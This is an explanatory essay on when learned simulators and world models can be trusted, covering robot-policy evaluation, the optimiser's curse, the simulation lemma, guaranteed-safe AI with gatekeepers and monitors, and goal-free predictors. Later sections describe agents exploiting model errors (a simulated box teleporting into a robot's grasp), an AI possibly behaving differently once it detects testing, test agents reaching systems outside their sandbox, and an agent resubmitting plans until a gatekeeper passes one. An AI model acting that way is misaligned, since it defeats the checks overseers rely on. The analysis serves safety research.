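*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind's robotics team, reports a larger comparison. The team adapted Veo, a general video model, to respond to a robot's movements, then compared its results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The adapted model predicted which versions would do better, even after the team edited unfamiliar objects and backgrounds into the scenes. The team also used it to look for unsafe behaviour. The comparison is a direct test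 of the kind Parker describes, and it supports using the model to rank policies on tasks like those five.

Makers of automated cars want learned simulators for situations they can't stage. In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo presented one, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates matching camera and laser-scanner data for events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can compare its ordinary traffic with recorded drives, but they have almost nothing to compare the tornado with. Convincing pictures are weak evidence of accuracy, because people can judge how a scene looks more easily than how far a car would skid in it. Such a simulator may still be useful for finding failures, since engineers can check those by other means, but a pass deserves much less weight.

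### Is reliability enough?

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if they come from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, so people could never trust one if trust required that. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, checks that results hold when the model's assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

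Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations in general, and their list is very close to the credentials that Winsberg and Parker discuss. Judged by that list, learned weather models do well. The history is long and publicly scored, experts at the National Hurricane Center compare the models with others every day, and a reader doesn't need to know why the forecasts are right.

Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that relying on learned models "makes us a little uncomfortable". Alvarado argues that a trustworthy simulation must rest on strong theory as well as good data and tests, a standard that would exclude most learned models.

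That demand seems too strict for a daily forecast. If a model without any physics has made better three-day track forecasts than its physics-based rivals for two seasons, a forecaster who ignores it because it lacks a theory will warn some towns too late. Physics-based forecasts aren't transparent either. They contain tuned formulas, and their makers can't always say why a particular forecast failed. The physics-based set missed two in five heat records in 2022 despite being built on excellent theory.

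Reliabilism has more trouble saying which process is the reliable one. FourCastNet trained without strong storms was a reliable forecaster of global weather and an unreliable one of Category 5 hurricanes, and its everyday scores couldn't show which description mattered on the day Hurricane Lee formed. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because the process behind any single result belongs to many types, some reliable and some not. Parker's context of use settles the problem by having the user stipulate the circumstances. The user then needs some reason to think that tomorrow's circumstances are among them, and that reason usually comes from physical understanding. Forecasters know that hurricanes get their energy from condensing moisture, so they can tell that a record of winter storms isn't evidence about hurricanes.

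Forecasters can use their understanding of the atmosphere to judge whether to trust a learned model, even if nobody understands its network. The National Hurricane Center uses learned and physics-based models together, and its specialists decide which best suits a given storm. When the two kinds disagree, the specialists at least know that something needs explaining.

Learned simulators allow a test that simulators built from physical laws don't. Sun and colleagues removed every strong hurricane from the training data, retrained the model and tested it on a strong hurricane. They trained five copies of that version, each from a different random starting point. The same test isn't possible for a surge model built from physical laws, because its developers can't unlearn what they already know. A developer who wants to claim that a learned model can handle unprecedented heat, or a street closure,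 could withhold the nearest examples and report how quickly the errors grow. This test can't cover conditions unlike anything in the record, which may include the climate of 2100.

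## What happens when an AI agent chooses actions by consulting a model

An AI agent can use a simulator to decide what to do. It may predict the results of many possible actions and take the one with the best predicted result, or it may practise inside the simulator until it learns a policy that does well there. Researchers call a model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions a world model.

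People usually decide which questions to ask of a model, but an agent that uses a model to choose actions makes that decision itself. It favours actions with high predicted rewards, including those whose rewards the model overestimates.

Suppose a warehouse robot can pick up a box in 10,000 ways, and its model correctly predicts the result of 9,900 of them. An evaluator who checks 59 ways at random has a 55 per cent chance of finding no errors, and the model does meet a required accuracy of 95 per cent on randomly chosen ways. But if the robot picks the way with the quickest predicted result, and the model wrongly predicts that one way will make the box jump into the robot's hand faster than any other way would work, the robot will choose that way every time. The random sample is therefore poor evidence of how the robot will perform.

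### The optimiser's curse

The same problem affects anyone who compares uncertain estimates and picks the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, analysed it for people making business decisions. Imagine several actions that are all worth exactly 0. The estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is right on average. The highest estimate is not, because the agent picks it partly for its error. With n actions, it is too high by an average of:

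n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ is the probability that a single estimate falls below x. Any of the n estimates can be the highest, and the other n − 1 must then lie below it. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed the expected maximum for many sample sizes, and a formula in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives it for 100 estimates.

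| Number of actions | Average error in the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

If all the actions are equally good, the agent loses nothing whichever it chooses, and the only harm is a false expectation. It can lose a lot when its estimates are less reliable for some actions than for others. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1 and the agent knows this exactly, while each untried action is worth 0 and its estimate has the same error as before. The agent will choose badly if any untried action looks better than the familiar one. The chance of that is 16 per cent with one untried action, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with 20.

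The problem shrinks as the true values of the actions move further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three actions with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average and belongs to the best action 73 per cent of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average error falls to 0.07 and the best action is chosen 98 per cent of the time.

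The table's assumptions may not fit a learned model. Errors are often related, since a model that leaves out a wall will give wrong estimates for every route through it. A million routes may contain far fewer than a million independent errors, which weakens the curse. But large errors may be much more common than the bell curve implies. DasGupta and colleagues also consider the Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape but produces extreme values far more often. The largest of 100 draws from it has a median of about 46, and the largest of a million about 459,000.

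Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using Bayes' rule before choosing. If true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate's error has a standard deviation of s, the best guess at the true value is the estimate divided by 1 + s². Suppose a familiar action has an estimate of 2 with s = 0.2, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 5 with s = 2. The adjusted values are 1.92 and 1, so the agent should choose the familiar action.

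If s is the same for every action, the adjustment shrinks all the estimates in proportion, and the same action still comes first. To improve the agent's choices, its designers therefore need to know where the model is less reliable and by how much.

### How far a small error can spread

An agent usually makes a series of choices, and an error at one step can affect all the later ones. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, the agent's situation at each moment is its state. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The value of a policy is the average total of the rewards it earns, with later rewards counting for less:

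value = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100.

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in the model can differ from its real value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it in a form that covers errors in both rewards and transitions. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them exactly. Assume also that, in every state and for every action, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε in total absolute difference. For example, if the true probabilities of two outcomes are 80 and 20 per cent and the model gives 79.5 and 20.5, the total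 difference is 1 per cent, so ε = 0.01. Then, for any policy:

|real value − value in the model| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 49.5 on a scale of 100. Here the model assigns half of ε, or 0.5 per cent of the probability, to the wrong states at each step. The agent can lose at most everything it could still earn, which is 100, discounted by one step. The loss is therefore at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100, or 0.495, per step. Adding up the discounted steps multiplies this by 100.

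The lemma describes a worst case, in which every error separates the best possible future from the worst. Most errors are milder, such as one that puts a robot's hand a millimetre from its true position. Lobel and Parr also show that the usual formula is too pessimistic, because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. Their own limit, for exact rewards, is:

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

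The tighter limit on the model's error is 33.1 instead of 49.5, and it is provably the smallest limit that holds in every case. The error reaches this limit for a machine that earns 1 at every step until it breaks for good, with a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking at each step. A model that leaves out the chance of breaking gives the machine a value of 100, but its real value is 66.9, a difference of 33.1.

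An agent that adopts whichever policy is best in the model could end up 66.2 worse off than with the policy that is best in reality. The model's estimate could be up to 33.1 too low for the best policy and up to 33.1 too high for the chosen one, and the two errors add. Planning over a shorter period reduces the possible loss considerably. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10, and the same model's estimate for a policy can be off by at most 0.43.

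An evaluator can't easily measure ε, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, including untried ones. Tests usually measure the average error on recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version of the lemma for this situation, with one term for the model's error and one for how much the agent's policy differs from the policy that produced the data. Even if the model fits its data perfectly, the second term grows as the agent behaves in new ways.

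### A formal version of adequacy

Under the simulation lemma, every error in the transitions is potentially harmful, but many don't matter to the agent's task. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard that ignores harmless errors. It resembles Parker's adequacy for purpose because it depends on what the agent will do with the model.

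Many planning methods begin with a rough score for every state and improve it repeatedly. For a given policy, the new score of a state is:

new score = average of (reward + γ × old score of the next state)

This is a Bellman update. Given a set of policies and a set of scorings, a model is value equivalent to the real environment if it produces the same updates as the environment for every combination of policy and scoring.

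Suppose a delivery robot leaves a lift and ends up in corridor A or corridor B, each with a probability of 50 per cent. Its model wrongly gives 90 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. If the two corridors are equally close to the delivery point, both might have a score of 8. Leaving out the reward and the discount, the correct update is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, and the model's update is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 8 = 8, so the model is sufficient for this scoring despite its wrong probabilities. If we add a second scoring in which A is worth 8 and B is worth 4, the correct update is 6 but the model gives 7.6, so the model is not sufficient for both.

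Adding policies or scorings can therefore remove models from the sufficient class but never add any. If the class must cover all possible policies and scorings, it contains only the model that describes the environment perfectly. If the designers' candidates don't include that model, none of their candidates is sufficient.

The class can shrink quickly in a small environment. A model with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Each independent pairing of a policy with a scoring gives 10 equations for these probabilities. If each of four policies always takes one action, and no two take the same one, then combining them with 10 independent scorings gives 40 pairings and 400 equations, which determine the whole model.

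This result seems to bring back the perfect model ideal that Parker rejects, at least for an agent with unlimited options. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that a weaker requirement avoids this. The model need only give the correct value for every policy in the set, not the correct update for every scoring. Several models can then qualify even when the set contains all policies, including some that get the background of an image right and others that get it wrong. The best policy in any of these models is also the best in reality.

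However, this guarantee can fail if designers leave out even one policy. If the omitted policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the agent may never use it. If it is a bad policy, the model may overvalue it and the agent may adopt it. A world model therefore has to be accurate enough about bad policies for the agent to avoid them.

The 2020 study by Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state. The tasks included moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the researchers limited the models' complexity. This supports Parker's claim that the most accurate model is not always the best one for a purpose, though these were small, simulated tasks with fixed rewards. An agent with a new reward needs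 different scorings, and a model trained on the old ones may not suffice.

### Putting policies in the wrong order

When an agent chooses between policies, the order of their values matters more than the exact values. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. In principle, a model could be incomplete without being exploitable if it gave equal values to some policies that really differ but never reversed a pair.

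The paper proves that no such model exists, except in trivial cases, when the agent can mix its actions in any proportions. Either the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or it reverses at least one pair. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the real value and lowers the predicted one, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. Limiting the agent to policies close to the best one doesn't remove the problem.

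The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it does not mean that every imperfect model is dangerous, because the reversed policies may have almost the same value. The paper therefore also asks when a model can't reverse two policies by more than a tolerance t in both the model and reality. Let d be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step, which is half of ε in the simulation lemma. Reversals larger than t are impossible if 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, is no more than:

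H = [(1 + t) + √((1 − t)² + 4t/d)] / 2

If the model misplaces 0.5 per cent of the probability and the designers accept reversals of up to 1 unit of reward, H is about 15 steps. If it misplaces 5 per cent, H falls to about 5 steps. These are worst-case guarantees, so a particular model may be safe for much longer.

### Agents that exploited errors, and attempts to prevent it

Some agents have found such errors in practice. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a policy meant to make a Unitree G1 humanoid robot grab a box. While training in a learned model, the agent found that moving the hand into a lifting pose made the box teleport into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and trained the model further on recordings of what happened. The corrected model no longer made the error.

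This repair makes the tested cases match the intended use again, because the agent's own choices determine which cases the researchers check. They may have to repeat the repair, since the agent could find another error in the corrected model. They also have to try the faulty policy in the real world, which is acceptable when a robot misses a box but not when a mistake could injure someone.

Another approach is to predict only a few steps at a time. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each simulated sequence, or rollout, from a state the agent had visited in the real environment. If a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it has gone wrong is 2.5 per cent after 5 steps and 63 per cent after 200. Their agent could still learn a long task because many short rollouts, starting at different points, covered all of it.

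Janner and colleagues first derived a guarantee which, taken literally, implied that the agent should not use the model at all, because it assumed that the model's errors would grow as fast as possible when the policy changed. They then measured the growth and found that errors increased more slowly when the model had more training data, which justified using the model for short rollouts. In tests with a simulated hopping robot, the model's predicted rewards closely followed the real ones, and 200-step rollouts worked less well than short ones.

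The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches this method. It says that simulated steps can outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once designers trust the model, but that real steps are still needed to limit its errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) varies the rollout length instead, ending a rollout when it leaves the region where the model seems accurate. Short rollouts keep errors from accumulating, but they don't help much against a single large error, such as a teleporting box, which can occur even in a one-step rollout.

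An agent doesn't always exploit its model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual rewards for an agent that swings up a simulated two-part pendulum. Over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, the average differences were small. The paper suggests this is because the agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so it can correct earlier mistakes. The comparison covers only one task, and the paper acknowledges that its models may be less accurate elsewhere.

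Designers who can't collect more data often make the agent pessimistic by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward where the model's predictions are uncertain. The penalty might be twice the standard deviation of the error. In the earlier example, the familiar action then scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the unfamiliar one 5 − 4 = 1, so the agent chooses the familiar one. MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, sends the agent to a state it can't leave whenever the agent enters a region where the model's predictions are too uncertain.

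To estimate uncertainty, designers often train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. Like climate models, the networks may agree because they share an error. Pessimism about uncertain predictions also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar actions that would have worked. Where mistakes do little harm, designers sometimes reward the agent for trying uncertain actions instead, to collect the missing data.

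*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to compare two simulated sequences and choose the one that looks more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism because people judging success at a maze might prefer a sequence in which the agent reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall. The method concentrates the comparisons where several networks disagree, on the assumption that agents are most likely to find errors there.

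In mazes of four sizes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 84–88 per cent to 94–97 per cent. But a program that knew the true rules made the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty but didn't test whether an agent trained in the repaired maze would still exploit its errors. In the largest maze, about 5 per cent of the predicted moves were still wrong, and a single false gap in a wall could mislead an agent looking for the shortest route.

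## Whether a model can be adequate for every action an AI agent might take

If an agent's model of a maze shows a gap that isn't there, the agent only loses time. A similar error in the model of an agent that runs a power grid could hurt people, so some researchers want a mathematical guarantee of safety before such an agent acts. Any such guarantee depends on a world model that is right about the dangers of every action the agent might take.

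### An AI that comes with a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that combine a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI can remain a black box.

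Some people think tests alone can't give enough assurance about the most capable systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, should overstate the range of what could happen. It need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if people succeeded in building them:

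- **Level 0:** There is no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data.
- **Level 1:** The model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect.
- **Level 2:** A learned system generates models of causes and effects, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed.
- **Level 3:** Human experts fully audit the causal models.
- **Level 4:** A proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
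- **Level 5:** There is no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

The video simulators that engineers use to compare robot policies belong at Level 1. Level 5 avoids the question of adequacy, but it works only for narrow guarantees, such as that a program never sends a message longer than 100 characters. Designers can mix levels, for example by using a stronger model of the AI's own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

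### Where the work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple launched. Work began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which blocks any output that fails the verifier's check.

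ARIA has since moved away from both aims. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained that general AI models were improving too fast to justify training specialised ones for the programme. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had also refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If such AI is openly available, people can run it without a gatekeeper, which limits the protection a gatekeeper can offer.

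Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She says in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will start with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in real use.

Software is easier to model closely than a power grid because people wrote the rules it follows. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This gives a much weaker guarantee, since a consistent model can be false.

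### Acting through what the model leaves out

Even a proof about software can miss a way of causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In one such attack, a program repeatedly reads the same row of a memory chip, which disturbs the neighbouring rows and can change the data stored there. A proof that assumes the memory works perfectly doesn't cover this attack.

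Agents can find such gaps without looking for them. Suppose an agent operates the valves of a town's water system, and its model computes the steady pressure in every pipe. The human operators have always taken a minute to close a large valve. The agent closes it in one second because that reaches the desired tank level sooner, and in the model nothing goes wrong. In reality, suddenly stopping the water sends a pressure wave along the pipe of size:

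ρcΔv

Here ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), c is the speed of the wave (about 1,200 metres a second) and Δv is the change in the water's speed. If the water was moving at 2 metres a second, the wave adds 2.4 million pascals, or 24 bar, which could burst a pipe built for 16 bar. Closing the valve evenly over a minute would add only 0.8 bar if the pipe is 1,200 metres long. The model had matched every measurement because nobody had closed a valve fast enough to cause such a large rise in pressure.

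The model was adequate for every use that anyone had listed. Evaluators can test only a finite list of uses, while even an agent that only writes 100-character messages with a set of 30 characters has more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible messages.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a critique of guaranteed safety, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that people can't obtain strong proofs about the physical world. For the rover that landed on Mars in 2021, for example, engineers verified that the landing software was free of internal bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich holds that nobody can prove safety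 in an open world, because the proof would require knowing exactly how uncertain to be. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says guaranteed safety merely moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, although an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument covers deliberate, large-scale attacks better than accidents, which can happen because an agent's model is poor, as when the agent in the water system bursts a pipe. And even if an AI has an accurate model, people may be unable to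 extract or audit it.

### Asking one question about every action

Designers don't have to list an agent's actions in advance if they ask the same question about each one, such as "will this burst a pipe?" In Parker's terms, predicting whether an action causes a stated harm is one purpose, however many actions there are, and a model can be adequate for it even if it is wrong about everything else.

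Predicting only whether an action leads to harm requires much less of the model, as the work on value equivalence suggests. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, predicting only the chance that each action leads directly to a harmful state imposes 40 conditions instead of 400. It also gives evaluators a definite hypothesis to test. If the model's predictions are right, the gatekeeper blocks only harmful actions.

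But the answers have to be right for the actions the agent chooses. Like the warehouse robot, the agent may prefer the few actions whose effects the model predicts wrongly, such as fast valve movements. Counting the question as one purpose doesn't narrow the range of circumstances the model has to cover.

Delayed harm further widens what the model must cover. A valve closed today might leave a tank empty next week, depending on the weather and on what the agent and the operators do in the meantime. Designers also have to choose which harms to specify. An agent that never bursts a pipe could still cut off a hospital's water, and each harm added to the specification brings new variables into the model. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable agent optimises against it. Ammann proposes specifying only the conditions the system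 must avoid, such as a pressure above 16 bar, instead of everything people value. Engineers can check such a specification, but it doesn't protect against harms they left out.

### Letting the model overstate danger

A model used only to prevent harm can safely err in one direction. Let h(a) be the true probability that action a causes harm, and m(a) the model's estimate. The model is adequate in this one-sided sense if, for every action the agent could take:

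m(a) ≥ h(a)

If the gatekeeper permits only actions for which m(a) is at most a limit t, then every permitted action has a true probability of harm of at most t, however the agent chooses among them. The optimiser's curse can still make the agent overestimate its rewards, but it can't raise the probability of harm above t.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be right without being exact. Ammann uses the same idea to answer Dickson, who argued that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a whole human body for years, when researchers in 2022 could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. She replies that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't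 infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It also misses another route to harm that Dickson had mentioned, in which someone inserts a dangerous sequence into a cell directly.

The water system shows how the cost varies. Suppose the pipe normally holds 6 bar and can withstand 16, so a wave may add up to 10. A model that assumes every valve closes instantly predicts a wave of 24 bar each time and forbids every closure. If the flow falls evenly over a time T of at least two seconds, the wave in a pipe of length L is smaller:

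2ρLΔv/T

With this formula, the gatekeeper can permit any closure that takes at least 4.8 seconds. Doubling the estimate as a precaution raises the minimum to 9.6 seconds, which prevents the agent from making the harmless closures in between.

At the extreme, a model could set m(a) = 1 for every action. It would never understate a danger and would require no knowledge of the world, but a gatekeeper using it would forbid everything. It would be as useless as the surge program that always outputs "no", which makes the opposite error. Designers therefore need a second requirement, for instance that the gatekeeper permit at least 90 per cent of the harmless actions. To meet it, the model must also not overstate danger too much.

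Forbidding every action may be unsafe too, because if a main has burst, somebody has to close a valve. Ammann's 2026 plan mentions limiting an action's harm relative to doing nothing. Under such a limit, the model has to overstate the danger of acting and understate the danger of doing nothing, because exaggerating the latter would make risky actions look acceptable.

Overstating what people might do restricts an AI especially severely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of things each person might do, and requiring the AI to be safe whichever they choose. But a self-driving car that had to be safe even if every nearby driver might swerve into it at any moment could hardly join a motorway. Narrowing the set makes the car useful again, but brings back the risk that a driver does something outside it.

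One-sided accuracy answers an argument from computability theory. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee mathematically that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* notes that many popular summaries took this to rule out designing complex AI without unintended consequences. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will do harm, but a gatekeeper doesn't need to. It can refuse any program it can't prove safe. It will refuse some safe programs, but it won't approve a dangerous one as long as the model is right.

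That condition is hard to meet. Many valves cut off most of the flow in the last part of their movement. If the flow falls only during the last fifth, a 10-second closure acts like a 2-second one and produces the full 24 bar, although it satisfies even the cautious 9.6-second rule. Doubling an estimate doesn't account for a factor the formula omits. To know that m(a) is never too low, designers have to know everything that could make h(a) high. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That judgment seems too sweeping for pipes, where engineers understand the physics well and can measure each valve, but much harder to dispute for an agent that talks to people. Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots either.

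### Confining the agent to a tested domain

Designers can restrict the agent instead of improving the model, much as regulators restrict lane-keeping systems to certain roads and speeds. If the agent may only close valves over a minute or more, the evidence from human operators applies to it directly. But this restriction also rules out every untested action, including all the harmless closures that take between about 5 seconds and a minute.

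A person or a monitoring system also has to notice when the agent is leaving the domain, even if the cause is an outside change, such as a new type of valve. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that compare observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. A self-driving car, for example, can't safely switch off in traffic, so its backup would follow a smaller set of core safety rules.

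Ammann describes a version in which the verifier only has to show that the backup can still recover, not that the agent is always safe. Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres, its level can rise by at most 0.1 metres a minute, and the backup takes 3 minutes to shut the inflow. The backup can prevent an overflow from any level up to 4.7 metres. If the system checks the level once a minute, it has to hand control to the backup at 4.6 metres. The agent can take any action below that level, and nobody has to verify its plans more than a minute or two ahead. The top 0.4 metres of the tank, or 8 per cent of its capacity, goes unused as a result.

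This works because water rises slowly and the backup can undo the agent's mistakes. The pressure wave from a fast valve crosses the 1,200-metre pipe in a second, so a monitor that reads the pressure once a minute would detect it only after the pipe had burst. A backup also cannot undo every mistake, since it cannot recall a message after someone has read it.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose an agent leaves its tested domain in 100 of 100,000 decisions, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of these but also goes off for 2 per cent of ordinary decisions. It raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, and misses 5 departures. Operators who find that more than 95 per cent of alarms are false will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

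In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems that their evaluators had assumed the test environments excluded. The boundary of a tested domain is therefore a claim about the world, and evaluators have to test it like any other.

A proof relative to a model holds only while the model is accurate, so it makes sense to check the model during use. Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitors but says they would be pointless if designers really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but not of one that depends on a model.

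### Extending trust step by step

Engineers can also enlarge the permitted domain as the record grows. In the water system, they could halve the shortest permitted closing time after each run of successes:

| Closing time | Pressure added by the wave | Total pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.8 bar | 6.8 bar |
| 30 seconds | 1.6 bar | 7.6 bar |
| 15 seconds | 3.2 bar | 9.2 bar |
| 7.5 seconds | 6.4 bar | 12.4 bar |
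| 3.75 seconds | 12.8 bar | 18.8 bar |

The pipe survives four settings and may burst at the fifth. Engineers who recorded only successes would have no warning of this. Engineers who also measured the pressure would see the added pressure double each time and would stop at 7.5 seconds, even if they had not known about waves beforehand. Stepwise extension is therefore much safer when harm builds up gradually and people can measure how close they are to it.

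Unlike the other restrictions, permitting new actions in steps provides evidence about them before anyone relies on them widely. It assumes that a failed step would be tolerable and, like any use of a track record in a new setting, that each step resembles the last in the ways that matter. In the meantime, the agent has to forgo actions that would have been harmless.

Testing for rare and serious harms can take impractically long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an action causes disaster less than once in a million times, evaluators need about 3 million trials without a disaster. At one trial a minute, that takes almost six years.

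Using or testing a system can also change the behaviour that its safety record measures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million safe miles may be weak evidence of an automated car's future safety if human drivers start to drive more aggressively around it. A capable AI might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards, in which case more testing would not help.

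They suggest giving the AI permission for a limited time, after which it stops or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a policy proven safe in the model for 1,000 steps has at least a 90 per cent chance of being safe in reality. For 10,000 steps, that minimum falls to 37 per cent.

### A predictor without goals

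Whatever the restrictions, something still has to estimate the danger of each action. If an agent does this, it may learn to understate the danger of actions that serve its goals. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals. It would estimate the probability of an answer to a question, and people could use it to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

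Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to approximate Bayesian reasoning over many theories instead of relying on the one that fits best. Suppose two theories of the water system fit all the data from slow closures equally well, but only one includes the pressure wave. If the predictor gives that theory a probability of 30 per cent, and the theory implies that a fast closure will burst the pipe, the estimated probability of a burst is at least 30 per cent. A gatekeeper with a limit of 1 per cent would block the closure. The method therefore leads to caution when the data can't settle which theory is right, provided that the right theory is among those considered and has enough weight.

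The proposed guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the estimates approach the correct Bayesian probabilities as computing power grows. More computing power doesn't make up for missing data, and the theory provides less information about how accurate a predictor of practical size will be.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) argues that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, because nothing in the training rewards the coordination. The proof relies on assumptions about training and on the premise, which the paper argues for, that such patterns are rare to begin with. People could still use an honest predictor inside an agent.

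Hatfield-Dodds thinks turning a predictor into an agent is trivial. A user can ask the predictor which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again, and a few lines of code can automate the loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say it calls for technical safeguards, security and law.

An agent that keeps proposing plans until one is approved poses a further problem, because the predictor has to underestimate harm only once. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes a harmful action 1 time in 10,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that proposes 10,000 harmful variants of a plan has a 63 per cent chance of getting one through. If the gatekeeper shuts the agent down after ten refusals, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, but if the predictor is cautious, the gatekeeper will also shut down agents whose ten refused plans were harmless.
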